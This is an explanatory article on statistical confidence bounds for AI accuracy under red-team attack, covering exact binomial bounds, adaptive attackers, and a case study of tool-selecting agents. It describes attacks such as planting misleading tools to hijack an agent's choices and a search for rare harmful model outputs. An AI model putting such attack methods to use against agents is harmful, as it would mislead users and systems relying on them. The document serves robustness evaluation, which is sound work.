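# Confidence bounds on worst-case accuracy when the attacker adapts

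## What a bound on accuracy under attack refers to

Evaluators often test an AI system by attacking it many times to make it fail and counting the failures, which is called red teaming or adversarial testing. They report either accuracy (the share of attacks the system withstood) or attack success rate (the share it did not). Because the results of any finite number of attacks depend partly on chance, a careful evaluator also reports a confidence bound, which is a limit on the true accuracy, calculated from the results at a stated confidence level, usually 95%.

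The standard bounds are derived for independent trials, such as repeated tosses of one coin. Attacks are rarely independent, because a competent attacker uses the results of earlier attacks to choose the next one. How much this matters depends on which accuracy the bound refers to, and the same count of failures can be evidence about at least four different accuracies.

### The example and its terms

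An evaluator attacks a customer-service chatbot 1,000 times, trying each time to make it reveal another customer's address. The attack succeeds 3 times, so the observed failure rate is 0.3% and the observed accuracy is 99.7%.

Each of the 1,000 scored attempts is a *trial*. A trial may contain several *rounds*, where a round is one move by the attacker and the system's response, after which the attacker may change the attack. For example, Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantifying Distributional Robustness of Agentic Tool-Selection*, attacked language-model agents that pick a software tool from a catalogue to meet a user's request. The attacker planted misleading tools in the catalogue, watched which tool the agent picked, and revised the planted tools, for up to ten rounds. A wrong pick in any round ended the trial as a failure. A thousand such trials may contain close to 10,000 rounds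 but produce only 1,000 results.

The *failure rate* is the probability that a trial ends in failure, and accuracy is one minus the failure rate. The failure rate depends on both the system and the method of attack, so the chatbot has different failure rates against crude and clever requests.

If the evaluator draws each attack at random from a large fixed library and starts a fresh conversation every time, the trials are independent and identically distributed (*i.i.d.*). This means that no trial affects another and all have the same probability of failure. This holds even if some prompts are far more dangerous than others, because every trial has the same chance of drawing a dangerous one.

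An *adaptive attacker* chooses the next attack after seeing earlier outcomes. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, write such a strategy as a function: everything observed so far goes in, and the choice of what to test next comes out. Imagine that the chatbot first fails at trial 412, on a message that purports to come from a courier company. The attacker drops everything else and works on courier messages. Trial 413 now has a different chance of failure from the one it would have had if trial 412 had gone the other way. The quantity that describes it is the *conditional failure rate*, the probability that the next trial fails given everything that has happened so far:

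$$r_t = P(\text{trial } t \text{ fails} \mid \text{trials } 1, \dots, t-1).$$

With i.i.d. trials $r_t$ is the same number throughout. With an attacker who learns, it moves about, and nobody observes it directly.

The *attack class* is the stated set of attacks or attack strategies that a claim is meant to cover. For the chatbot, it might be "English text messages of up to 2,000 characters, over at most ten rounds".

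### What 95% confidence promises

Say the evaluator puts the count of 3 in 1,000 through some procedure and obtains the statement "the failure rate is at most 0.8%, with 95% confidence". (The exact binomial, or Clopper-Pearson, bound gives roughly this figure.) The 95% describes the procedure. Whatever the true failure rate $p$ may be, the procedure produces a limit $U$ that satisfies

$$P_p(p \le U) \ge 0.95,$$

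so that it yields a false statement in at most 5% of the evaluations to which anyone applies it.

Jerzy Neyman (1937), in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation Based on the Classical Theory of Probability*, gave this idea its modern form. A statistician who always follows a 99% procedure will, in the long run, be right in about 99% of cases, even if every case is a different problem, provided each calculation is correct for its own problem. Neyman then asked whether, once the data are in and the limits have come out as 1 and 2, the true value lies between 1 and 2 with probability 99%. His answer was "obviously in the negative", because the true value is a fixed number that either lies between those limits or does not.

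Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 different chatbots with 1,000 i.i.d. trials each, and every chatbot really fails 1% of the time. About seven will show exactly 3 failures, and the limit the procedure gives for them, "at most 0.8%", will be false. The procedure still meets its 95% level, because it gives a false limit only for chatbots that show 4 or fewer failures. That is about 29 of the 1,000, and a 95% level allows 50. But anyone who called each chatbot with 3 failures 95% likely to be under the limit would be wrong every time.

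Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, call this mistake the fundamental confidence fallacy. The fallacy is to apply a probability that held before the data were collected to one particular result. As *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains, calculating a 95% probability for this one chatbot requires a prior distribution, an assumption made before testing about how common chatbots of each quality are. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* found the misreading in every population that researchers had studied, including people with long experience.

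The statement also does not mean that the chatbot is safe. At a failure rate of 0.8%, a million attacks of the same kind would still produce 8,000 disclosures, and whether that is tolerable is not a statistical question.

Neyman noted in a footnote that the long-run frequency is right only if the data follow the probability law that the statistician assumed. When an attacker learns from earlier trials, the data are not i.i.d., so the 95% confidence level needs a different derivation.

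### Four accuracies behind one count

The simplest quantity to bound is *accuracy under one fixed attack distribution*. The evaluator specifies a way of generating attacks, such as random draws from the library, and asks how often the chatbot would withstand such attacks in the long run. According to Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, an attack success rate has a definite meaning only once the evaluator has fixed the criteria for success, a distribution over the attacker's goals, the conditions of the attack, and the rule for combining individual attempts into a score. The combining rule is easy to overlook, but it can change the score even when the chatbot and the attacks stay the same. If the chatbot fails 0.3% of single attempts, and the evaluator instead gives the attacker ten independent attempts at each goal and counts any success,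 the failure rate becomes $1 - 0.997^{10}$, or about 3%. Chouldechova and colleagues also separate the criteria for success from the judge, often another language model, that applies them, so a bound calculated from the judge's verdicts covers only the leaks that the judge recognises.

Random tests drawn from a fixed distribution can miss rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an adversary searching for the failure may well find it.

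Once the attacker adapts, there may be no single distribution to refer to, though there is still a fact about the attacks that the attacker made. It is the *average conditional failure rate*,

$$\bar r_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t .$$

*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) uses the same kind of average to decide which of two forecasters did better, with baseball games and weather reports as the trials. It assumes nothing about how the underlying probabilities change over time, and even allows an opponent to set each one after seeing the forecasts, so the average also suits an adaptive attack. But, as the paper points out, doing better *on average* is different from doing better *always*. Suppose the chatbot's conditional failure rate is 0.1% for the first 900 trials and then, after the attacker finds the courier messages, 2.1% for the last 100. The average is 0.3%,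 in line with the 3 failures observed. A bound on that average could be correct even though the attacker's success rate in the last 100 trials was seven times the average.

The average also describes only one run of the evaluation. In a rerun, the attacker's early attempts would have different results, so it would try different attacks later and end with a different $\bar r_n$. The average doesn't indicate typical performance either, because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, an adaptive tester seeks out difficult cases.

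*Worst-case accuracy* is the lowest accuracy that any attack in the attack class can produce. Write $\mathcal{A}$ for the class, $s$ for one strategy in it, and $a(s)$ for the probability that the system gets through a trial against $s$ without failing. Then

$$a_{\min} = \min_{s \in \mathcal{A}} a(s).$$

If the class of strategies is infinite and none attains the lowest value, the greatest lower bound replaces the minimum. A strategy here is a rule for a whole trial, and it can respond to the system's replies from round to round. Under this definition, an attacker who learns between trials moves from one strategy in the class to another.

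Worst-case accuracy over a class of attack strategies can depend heavily on whether a strategy may choose a different attack for each input. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) tested several defences for image classifiers on 660 adversarial versions of each image. A defence called CAT had an accuracy of 0.307 under the single attack that lowered it most, the highest such figure among the defences. When an image counted as correct only if the classifier got all 660 versions right, CAT's accuracy was 0.003, the lowest among the defences. The 0.307 applies to an attacker that must use one attack for all images, and the 0.003 to an attacker that can see each image and choose the most damaging version.

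A claim about worst-case accuracy must also state where the class of attacks ends, because otherwise it has no definite content. Research on image classifiers had a conventional limit, such as changing no pixel by more than 8 parts in 255. For language models, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, observe that researchers almost always leave the attacks unbounded. If any input is allowed, the attacker can write "please repeat the following" and attach the harmful text. Such requests may bring the minimum accuracy close to zero and teach nobody anything.

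The owner of the chatbot usually cares about *accuracy in later use*, which is how often the system will behave correctly after release with the people who actually use it. This may be much higher than 99.7%, since most customers are not attackers, or much lower, if a determined group finds an attack that the evaluator missed. The system may also change. Rando and colleagues note that companies silently update many influential language models, so it is unclear which version anyone has tested. If later attackers stay inside the class, the system stays as it was, and the mix of tasks does not change, then accuracy in later use is an average of values $a(s)$ and cannot fall below $a_{\min}$. A guaranteed minimum for worst-case accuracy would therefore also hold for accuracy in later use whenever those conditions are met, and this is the main reason for wanting one.

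### Attacks bound the worst case from above only

The definition of a minimum settles what attack data can establish about it. For every strategy $s$ in the class,

$$a_{\min} \le a(s).$$

Suppose an evaluator has shown, with 95% confidence, that accuracy under $s$ is at most $U$. Since $a_{\min} \le a(s)$, worst-case accuracy is also at most $U$, with the same confidence. If the evaluator has instead shown that accuracy under $s$ is at least $L$, worst-case accuracy may still be below $L$, because it can be anything from zero up to $a(s)$.

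In the example, if the 1,000 trials were i.i.d. attacks of one kind, the same binomial calculation gives a one-sided lower limit of about 99.2% and a one-sided upper limit of about 99.92% on accuracy under that attack. The upper limit also applies to worst-case accuracy, but the lower limit does not. If the class of attacks includes requests written as poems, and the chatbot gives in to those half the time, its worst-case accuracy is at most 50%. An evaluator who never tried a poem would still have recorded the same 3 failures.

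The same asymmetry holds when the attacker adapts. As long as each attack came from the class and the system did not change during the test, every conditional accuracy $1 - r_t$ is at least $a_{\min}$, and so is their average. A valid upper bound on the average is therefore also an upper bound on $a_{\min}$, but a lower bound on the average implies nothing about $a_{\min}$.

Researchers have long attacked image classifiers to obtain an upper bound on their robust accuracy. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that they do this because checking every permitted change to an image is computationally infeasible in general, and that a stronger attack gives a tighter bound. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues showed how loose the bound can be in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018). They used the term *obscurity*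 for the gap between the loss under the worst permitted change and the loss a particular attacker causes, and measured it by attacking published defences again with stronger methods. Accuracy fell from 75% in the original evaluation to below 10% for a defence called PixelDefend, and from 75% to zero for another called the High-level Guided Denoiser. Testing more images with the original attacks would have narrowed the confidence interval around 75% without bringing it closer to the worst-case accuracy.

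Yeon and colleagues nevertheless describe their lower bound as a guarantee on the agent's worst-case performance. It bounds the agent's average accuracy over randomly drawn user requests, against one simulated attacker that revises its tools in a particular way. Even a bound of 90% would not have ruled out lower accuracy against a cleverer attacker following the same rules. In fact, they found that planting tools succeeded almost every time within ten rounds. This result does apply to the worst case, because accuracy against the simulated attacker was near zero and worst-case accuracy can't be higher than that.

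## The exact binomial bound

Suppose for now that the chatbot's 1,000 trials really were i.i.d., with a single failure rate $p$. The number of failures $X$ in $n$ trials then follows the binomial distribution, and the probability of $k$ or fewer failures is

$$P_p(X \le k) = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}.$$

The evaluator saw 3 failures. If the true failure rate were 0.5%, 26% of such evaluations would show 3 or fewer, so the result gives little reason to rule out 0.5%. If the rate were 1%, only 1% of evaluations would show so few. At a rate of 0.77%, the probability of 3 or fewer failures is 5%, so 0.77% is the evaluator's 95% upper limit.

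In general, the evaluator chooses an error probability $\alpha$, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence. The upper limit is the largest failure rate at which $k$ or fewer failures still has probability at least $\alpha$:

$$U(k) = \max\{\,p : P_p(X \le k) \ge \alpha\,\}.$$

C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published the method in 1934. Statisticians call it exact because it works directly with binomial probabilities instead of approximating them with a normal curve, as *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) explains. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, describes it as inverting a test, in which the statistician tests every possible failure rate against the data and keeps the ones the test does not reject.

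The two-sided version allows an error probability of $\alpha/2$ at each end. For 3 failures in 1,000 trials and $\alpha = 5\%$, it gives an interval from 0.06% to 0.87%. An evaluator who only worries that the failure rate is higher than stated can allocate the whole 5% to the upper end, which lowers the upper bound to 0.77%, but has to choose this before seeing the data.

### Calculating the limit

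Imagine that a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each trial, with every value equally likely, and counts the trial as a failure if the number is below $p$. This reproduces $n$ independent trials with failure rate $p$. More than $k$ trials fail exactly when the $(k+1)$-th smallest of the $n$ numbers is below $p$. That number follows a Beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k$, so the upper limit is a quantile of this distribution:

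$$U(k) = B(1-\alpha;\; k+1,\; n-k).$$

Here $B(q; a, b)$ is the $q$-quantile of the Beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$. Most statistical software can calculate it. In Python, for example, `scipy.stats.beta.ppf(0.95, 4, 997)` returns about 0.0077.

With no failures at all, the calculation needs no software. The probability of getting through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$, and setting this equal to $\alpha$ gives

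$$U(0) = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}.$$

For small failure rates this is close to $-\ln(\alpha)/n$. Since $-\ln(0.05)$ is 2.996, the 95% limit after $n$ trials without a failure is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. At 99% confidence the limit is about $4.6/n$.

| Failures in 1,000 trials | 95% upper limit on failure rate | 95% lower limit on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 99.70% |
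| 1 | 0.47% | 99.53% |
| 2 | 0.63% | 99.37% |
| 3 | 0.77% | 99.23% |
| 5 | 1.05% | 98.95% |
| 10 | 1.69% | 98.31% |

The limit with 3 failures is more than two and a half times the observed rate of 0.3%, while the limit with 10 failures is 1.7 times the corresponding observed rate. The relative uncertainty depends mostly on the number of failures observed, which is small for a robust system.

### Why the limit is right at least 95% of the time

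Fix the true failure rate $p$. In the thought experiment with random numbers, raising $p$ can turn successes into failures but never the reverse, so the probability of $k$ or fewer failures falls as $p$ rises. It follows that $U(k)$ is below $p$ exactly when $P_p(X \le k) < \alpha$. Let $k^*$ be the largest count for which this holds. The evaluator publishes a false limit only when the count is $k^*$ or lower, and so

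$$P_p\big(U(X) < p\big) = P_p(X \le k^*) < \alpha.$$

If there is no such count, the limit always holds. The argument works for every $p$ and $n$, including very small failure rates and samples.

The actual probability of a correct limit, called *coverage*, is usually higher than 95% because failures come in whole numbers. In the earlier example of chatbots that fail 1% of the time, the limit was false when there were 4 or fewer failures, which happened in 2.9% of evaluations. If the limit were also false at 5 failures, the error probability would be 6.6%, which exceeds the allowed 5%. The coverage is therefore 97.1%. For a chatbot with a failure rate of 0.2%, the coverage is 100% because even zero failures give a limit of 0.30%.

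Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, points out that $n$ trials can produce only $n+1$ failure counts and therefore only $n+1$ limits, so coverage can equal the stated level for at most $n+1$ values of $p$. Voráček removes the excess coverage by adding a random draw. With 3 failures in 1,000 trials, the draw places the limit between 0.63% and 0.77%, the ordinary limits for 2 and 3 failures. Coverage is then exactly 95%, and Voráček proves that no valid interval can be tighter. But two evaluators with identical data would publish different limits, and a dishonest one could repeat the draw until a low limit came up.

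Other methods give tighter limits, but their coverage may sometimes fall below 95%. According to Thulin, in large samples the exact one-sided limit is on average about $1/(2n)$ further from the true rate than the best approximate limits, or 0.05 percentage points for 1,000 trials. The approximate methods tend to fail when the true rate is close to 0 or 1. With 250 trials and true rates between 1% and 99%, the coverage of the Jeffreys interval, a popular two-sided 95% interval, fell as low as about 88%.

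The textbook interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, does much worse. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, calculated that with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 and about 600 trials, this nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only 45% of the time. In the other 55% of cases there are no failures, so the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 0%. A robust AI system is likely to produce no failures, which is a good reason to use the exact bound even though it takes slightly more work.

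### The conditions

Thulin remarks that binomial data are unusual in that a statistician can often be sure the assumed distribution is the true one. In an attack test, that assurance has to come from the way the evaluator ran it. The bound holds for the evaluator's claim if all of the following are true:

1. The evaluator fixed the number of trials in advance.
2. Every trial had the same failure rate.
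3. No trial affected another.
4. The trials were a random sample from the population that the claim is about.
5. The scorer recorded every result correctly.

The evaluator fixes the number of trials by writing it down before starting and keeping to it. Suppose instead that the evaluator wants to claim a failure rate below 0.3% and will stop as soon as the data support that claim. After 1,000 trials, the claim requires zero failures. If there has been one failure, the evaluator continues to 1,580 trials, where a single failure also gives a limit just under 0.3%. A chatbot whose true rate is exactly 0.3% passes at the first look with probability 5.0% and at the second with probability 2.6%, so the real error probability is 7.6%, and further looks would raise it more. Voráček describes the same problem for an evaluator who finds the planned sample inconclusive and cannot run another test because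 the first has already used up the permitted error probability.

To keep the failure rate constant, a tester has to freeze the model version, its instructions and its settings, and draw every attack at random from the same library. A developer can do all of this, but an outside tester who reaches the model through a company's online service can control the draws and has to trust the company not to change the model during the test.

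Trials are independent only if each conversation starts without memory or files from earlier trials. Similar attacks can also make trials dependent. If an evaluator draws 100 attacks and tries ten paraphrases of each, and the paraphrases of an attack always succeed or fail together, the 1,000 results are equivalent to only 100 independent trials. The limit after no failures is then 3.0% instead of 0.30%. An attacker who learns from earlier trials breaks both independence and the constant failure rate, even if the evaluator fully resets the chatbot each time.

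Drawing attacks at random from a library ensures that the bound applies to that library, but no test design can ensure that the library resembles the attacks people will try after release.

The evaluator can check the scorer's accuracy but can't guarantee it by design. If the real failure rate is $p$ and the scorer catches at least a share $s$ of real failures, the recorded failure rate is at least $s\,p$. So if $U$ is a valid upper limit on the recorded rate, the real rate is at most $U/s$. If the scorer catches 80% of leaks, the chatbot's upper limit rises from 0.77% to 0.97%. False alarms don't invalidate this limit, since they only raise the recorded rate. But the evaluator has to estimate $s$, usually by having people check a sample of responses, and that estimate has a margin of error.

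### Plain sampling and rare failures

Even when every condition holds, an evaluator needs a very large sample to show that a failure rate is very low. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1% takes 299 trials without a failure. A limit of 0.1% takes 2,995, a limit of 0.01% takes 29,956, and a limit of one in a million takes about 3 million. These are minimums, and a system that meets the limit may still not pass. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the permitted 0.1%, has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials.

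Estimating a rare failure rate takes more trials than showing that it is below some limit. McGrath and Burke argue that the margin of error should be proportional to the rate, because a margin of 0.04 percentage points is reasonable for a rate of 0.1% but useless for a rate of one in a million. For a margin of 40% of the true rate, the exact interval needs about 34,000 trials at a rate of 0.1% and 34 million at one in a million. The approximate intervals they compared need about 25,000 and 25 million.

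*CC-Cert* (Pautov, Tursynbek et al., 2021) aims to bound the probability that a random rotation, shift or change of brightness alters a classifier's decision about an image. The paper notes that an exact binomial bound of 1 in 10,000 takes at least 10,000 altered copies of each image (at 95% confidence it takes about 30,000). Its own method measures how far each alteration moves the classifier's output probabilities, which is more informative than whether the decision changed, and it reports bounds as low as $10^{-10}$ from 6,000 copies per image. However, the method requires assumptions about the distribution of these movements that the binomial bound doesn't need. The paper considers only random alterations and leaves the worst case to future work.

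Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, studied the probability that a language model gives a harmful response to one fixed prompt. A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token at random according to probabilities it calculates, so the same prompt can produce different responses. Separate responses to one prompt are i.i.d., so the two-sided exact interval applies.

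The lower end of that interval is usually zero. It is the smallest failure rate at which the probability of seeing at least the observed number of failures is $\alpha/2$ or more. When no failures are observed, this probability is 1 at every failure rate, including zero, so the sample can't show that the model ever fails. If the model gives a harmful response once in ten million requests, an evaluator needs about seven million responses for an even chance of seeing one.

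Nazeri and colleagues get a positive lower limit on the failure rate from the token probabilities. All possible responses form a tree in which each step adds one token. The probability of a response is the product of the token probabilities along its path, and the exact failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all harmful responses. The full tree is far too large to search, but the total probability of the different harmful responses found so far can't exceed the failure rate, so it is a valid lower limit. The method assumes that once a response becomes harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows, so the search can stop there and add the probability of the whole branch.

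To find harmful branches quickly, the method uses the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The researchers averaged the activations for 64 harmful responses and for 64 harmless ones, and took the difference as a direction associated with harm. The search then extends whichever unfinished response ranks highest on a combination of similarity to this direction and probability. If the direction is a poor guide, the search finds less and the limit is lower, but still correct. If the scorer is right, the limit holds with certainty rather than with 95% confidence. It also never falls as the search continues, whereas the lower limit from plain sampling jumps when a failure turns up. However, the method needs access to the model's internals, and each limit applies to one prompt with particular settings.

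Nazeri and colleagues ran seven experiments on three openly available models, Phi-4, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, with prompts that asked for dangerous or illegal information. In six of the experiments, a response counted as harmful if it contained any term on a list. This crude scorer can also flag harmless mentions. Each method had a budget of only 1,000 tokens per setting. Where plain sampling found no failures, its upper limits ranged from 3.8%, which corresponds to about 95 responses, to 28.4%, which corresponds to about 11.

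In five of the experiments, plain sampling never found a harmful response, so its lower limit was always zero. The guided search nearly always found some, but its highest lower limit in any experiment was about 1.3 in a million, and many were below one in a trillion. For one prompt to Llama 3.2 3B, the best lower limit from the guided search was 0.00006% and the upper limit from plain sampling was 4.9%, so the true rate could lie anywhere across a factor of about 80,000. The search did show how some failures happen. In one case, it found an unlikely opening token after which the model gave the forbidden answer.

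In the other two experiments, harmful responses were common enough at some settings for plain sampling to find them, and at those settings the guided search did far worse. At one setting, about 10% of Llama 3.1 8B's sampled responses were harmful, and the exact binomial lower limit was 2.7%. The lower limit from the guided search was $6 \times 10^{-16}$, because the search had found only a few of the many ways the model could fail, each with a minute probability.

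## Treating a ten-round attack as one trial

When an attacker learns from each round, the rounds depend on one another, so an evaluator can't count them as separate trials in the binomial bound. The main way to keep the bound is to count the whole ten-round attack as one trial. The evaluator lets the attacker adapt throughout, records a single success or failure at the end, and resets the attacker and the system before the next trial. If the evaluator runs a thousand trials, only the thousand final results need to be i.i.d.

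### Why dependence within a trial is harmless

Suppose an attacker has ten rounds in which to get an address out of the chatbot. Write $h_r$ for the probability that the chatbot fails in round $r$, given that it got through the rounds before. The probability that it gets through the whole trial is

$$a(s) = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_{10}).$$

This is the product rule for conditional probabilities, which holds whether or not the rounds are independent. If $h_r$ is 0.1% in the first five rounds and 1% in the last five, because the attacker has learned something by then, the accuracy is 94.6%. Every trial that starts from the same state and uses the same strategy $s$ has the same $a(s)$, so the evaluator can estimate it directly from the share of trials that end in success, without knowing the ten separate values.

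A trial can be thought of as a computer program that takes in fresh random numbers and prints "success" or "failure". The random numbers determine the user's request, the attacker's wording and the system's replies. However complicated the program is, running it 1,000 times with fresh random numbers gives 1,000 i.i.d. results.

The reset between trials has to be complete, because the argument no longer works if learning carries over from one trial to the next. The attacker must forget what happened, the system must lose its memory of the conversation, and anything the attacker planted must be removed. The attacker may study the system for as long as it likes before the first trial, provided it then freezes its strategy. These conditions are easy to meet when the attacker is a language model. A human attacker can't forget on request, so the evaluator would need a new person for every trial,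 drawn at random from a pool of attackers.

### Two versions of one experiment

Yeon and colleagues tested tool-selecting agents this way. The agent has a catalogue of 300 tools, and a search program picks the ten whose descriptions best match the user's request, called the *slate*. The agent reads the names and descriptions on the slate and picks one tool, but it can't see how any of them works inside. The attacker, another language model, can't change the agent, the search program or the original tools, but it can insert five tools of its own and replace them after each round. The agent passes a trial only if it picks a suitable tool in all ten rounds.

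The researchers tried five kinds of attack. The most effective made useless tools look attractive, and the next most effective pushed suitable tools off the slate. The other three tried to get the agent to accept excessive permissions, refuse to choose a tool, or choose a related tool that did the wrong job.

Yeon and colleagues submitted the first version of the work in October 2025 and called the method ToolCert. They reported the lower end of a 95% exact binomial interval on accuracy, which they called a guarantee on worst-case performance. Against the attractive-looking tools, this bound was 0.18 after one round, 0.01 after five and 0.00 after ten. ICLR 2026 lists the work as *Certifying Robustness of Agent Tool-Selection Under Adversarial Attacks*, with the method renamed CATS and the same claim in the abstract.

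A lower bound is also an odd way to show that an agent performs badly. One success in two trials would give a lower bound of about 1%, but that would reflect the tiny sample rather than a weak agent. With 1,000 trials, the lower bound is within about three percentage points of the observed accuracy, so the finding that the agent is fragile stands, though an upper bound would have shown it directly.

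The later version, in circulation by May 2026, does report an upper bound on how often the agent picks a suitable tool. Yeon and colleagues describe the bound as conservative and conditional on a declared distribution of inserted tools. This version calls the method LLMCert-T and the attacker a generator, and it renames the attack with attractive tools "distractor selection". For the distractor test, with Llama 3.1 8B as the agent and Gemma 3 4B as the attacker, the results were as follows.

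| Attack | 95% upper limit on accuracy |
|---|---|
| No inserted tools | 0.81 |
| 1 round | 0.50 |
| 5 rounds | 0.30 |
| 10 rounds | 0.20 |
| Equal budget, no feedback (two samplers) | 0.37 and 0.43 |

These upper limits and the lower limits published in October are for different accuracies, so a reader shouldn't combine them into one interval. A limit of 0.20 means that the agent got through about 180 of the 1,000 ten-round trials, whereas in the first version it got through almost none. The agent also did worse than before when there was no attack.

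The last row of the table shows how much the attacker gained from watching the agent. The gap between the two upper limits is wide enough to show that the accuracies differ, although comparing upper limits doesn't always prove this. If the samplers without feedback also ran 1,000 trials each, an upper limit of 0.37 corresponds to an observed accuracy of about 0.345 and a lower limit of about 0.32. That lower limit is well above 0.20, so feedback lowered the agent's accuracy, and an evaluation with the same budget but no adaptation would have made the agent look considerably more robust.

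### Why the upper bound carries over

Worst-case accuracy over any attack class that includes this attacker is no higher than accuracy under this attacker, so the upper limit of 0.20 applies to it too. A stronger attacker could invalidate a lower limit, but not this upper one.

In the later version, the researchers added a defence to the search program and repeated the test in which the attacker crowds suitable tools off the slate. The upper limit on accuracy was 0.45 when the attacker didn't know about the defence, and fell to 0.24 when they told the attacker how it worked. The first figure was still a valid upper limit on worst-case accuracy, but a loose one. If the first test had used 1,000 trials, its lower limit would have been about 0.40. It would have been wrong to publish that as guaranteed worst-case accuracy, because accuracy fell below it once the attacker knew how the defence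 worked.

The later version also compares accuracy with and without an attack more soundly. It subtracts the upper confidence limit under attack from the lower limit without one, so uncertainty in either estimate makes the calculated drop in accuracy smaller. For distractor selection, this difference averages about 0.61 over 16 attacker-agent pairs. For the attack that induces refusals and the one that diverts the agent to a related tool, the difference is almost zero or inconsistent.

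This analysis doesn't estimate how often the agent will pick well after release. If nobody plants tools in the catalogue, accuracy may be close to 0.8, and the limit of 0.20 doesn't apply.

### What the limit of 0.20 depends on

A language model judged whether each pick was suitable. To check it, two of the researchers labelled 200 results without seeing its verdicts, and a third person settled their disagreements. The judge matched the final human label in 186 cases, or 93%. It accepted 8 unsuitable picks and rejected 6 suitable ones.

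Only wrong rejections can make an upper limit on accuracy too low, because each one can turn a real success into a recorded failure. The researchers recalculated the limit only for wrong acceptances. The judge had wrongly accepted one pick in the 40 distractor results they checked, and correcting for errors at that rate lowers the limit from 0.20 to 0.18. But the judge had also wrongly rejected one of the 40, and correcting for that error alone raises the limit to about 0.23.

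One error in 40 also gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. The exact binomial upper bound on the true rate is 13%, at 97.5% confidence. Real accuracy can't be more than the recorded accuracy plus the share of trials that the judge wrongly failed, so adding this 13% to a 97.5% upper limit on recorded accuracy gives a limit of about 0.34 with 95% confidence overall. This is still far below the accuracy without an attack, but well above 0.20. Having people check more trials would narrow the gap with little effort.

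The 1,000 trials reuse requests from a public benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. In the October version, each trial took a benchmark request, picked one of five paraphrases and set it in a paragraph of narrative. If the evaluator draws requests at random for every trial, the results are i.i.d. and the limit is valid for that benchmark. The limit is less certain for users' requests in general, because ten trials on one request reveal less about other requests than ten trials on different ones. As an extreme case, suppose there were only 100 requests, each used ten times, and the agent got the same result every time it repeated a request. The 180 successes would then give only as much information as 18 successes in 100 trials, and the upper limit for users' requests in general would be about 0.26.

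Reusing requests can also undo the reset. The pseudocode in the October version clears the attacker's record of the agent's previous pick only once, before the first trial. If that pseudocode were followed literally, the attacker would start a repeated request with what it had learned the first time. The later version resets the attacker for every trial.

The limit also depends on the attacker and its budget. It was 0.39 with one inserted tool instead of five, and 0.09 with ten. Tools that the attacker had refined against a different agent and could no longer change gave limits between 0.35 and 0.47 against Llama 3.1 8B. A weak attacker thus produces a high upper limit, which is valid but uninformative about the worst case. A certificate of this kind should therefore name the attacker, the number of inserted tools and the number of rounds alongside the limit.

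The definition of success can greatly change the bound on accuracy. The researchers reran the one-round distractor test and let the agent try again after seeing that a tool hadn't worked. With two retries, the bound rose from 0.50 to 0.70. They recommend counting retries only for harmless tasks, since a second attempt can't undo a password leak.

### Failure per attempt and failure per attacker

Treating the whole attack as a trial changes what the failure rate refers to. With ten independent attempts, the chatbot's failure rate of 0.3% per attempt grew to about 3%. An attacker with 100 attempts succeeds with probability

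$$1 - 0.997^{100} \approx 26\%.$$

The evaluator calculated a 95% upper limit of 0.77% on the failure rate per attempt from 3 failures in 1,000, which corresponds to a limit of about 54% per attacker. A company could truthfully advertise 99.7% accuracy for a chatbot that fails against one in four persistent attackers.

The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but some goals are easier to achieve than others, and a second attempt at a hard goal is likely to fail like the first. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives each harmful query its own success rate $\theta$ per attempt. It counts a query as lost if at least one of $N$ independent attempts succeeds, so the expected share of lost queries is the average of $1-(1-\theta)^N$ over the queries. This function rises steeply at first and then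 flattens, so variation in $\theta$ makes the expected share smaller than it would be if every query had the average rate. If 0.3% of queries always succeed and the rest never do, a hundred attempts achieve no more than one. *The Great Pretender* (2026) also gives each query its own rate, but it measures how reliable an attack is and counts a query as lost only if every attempt succeeds, so more attempts lower the score.

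*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* models the variation with a Beta distribution, whose parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ it estimates from a small number of attempts per query. The predicted success rate within $N$ attempts is then

$$\mathrm{ASR}@N = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{B}(\alpha,\, \beta+N)}{\mathrm{B}(\alpha,\, \beta)},$$

where $\mathrm{B}$ is the Beta function. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 33.2$, for example, the average rate is 0.3% per attempt, and 100 attempts succeed on about 13% of queries. The prediction is only as good as the assumed shape of the distribution close to zero, and a few attempts per query reveal very little about that region. It is a useful extrapolation, but it doesn't have the guarantee of a binomial bound.

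If a single attempt succeeds 0.3% of the time on average, an attacker who makes repeated attempts without learning can therefore succeed anywhere from 0.3% to 26% of the time. An attacker who learns may do better than 26%, and the single-attempt rate is not enough to calculate how much better.

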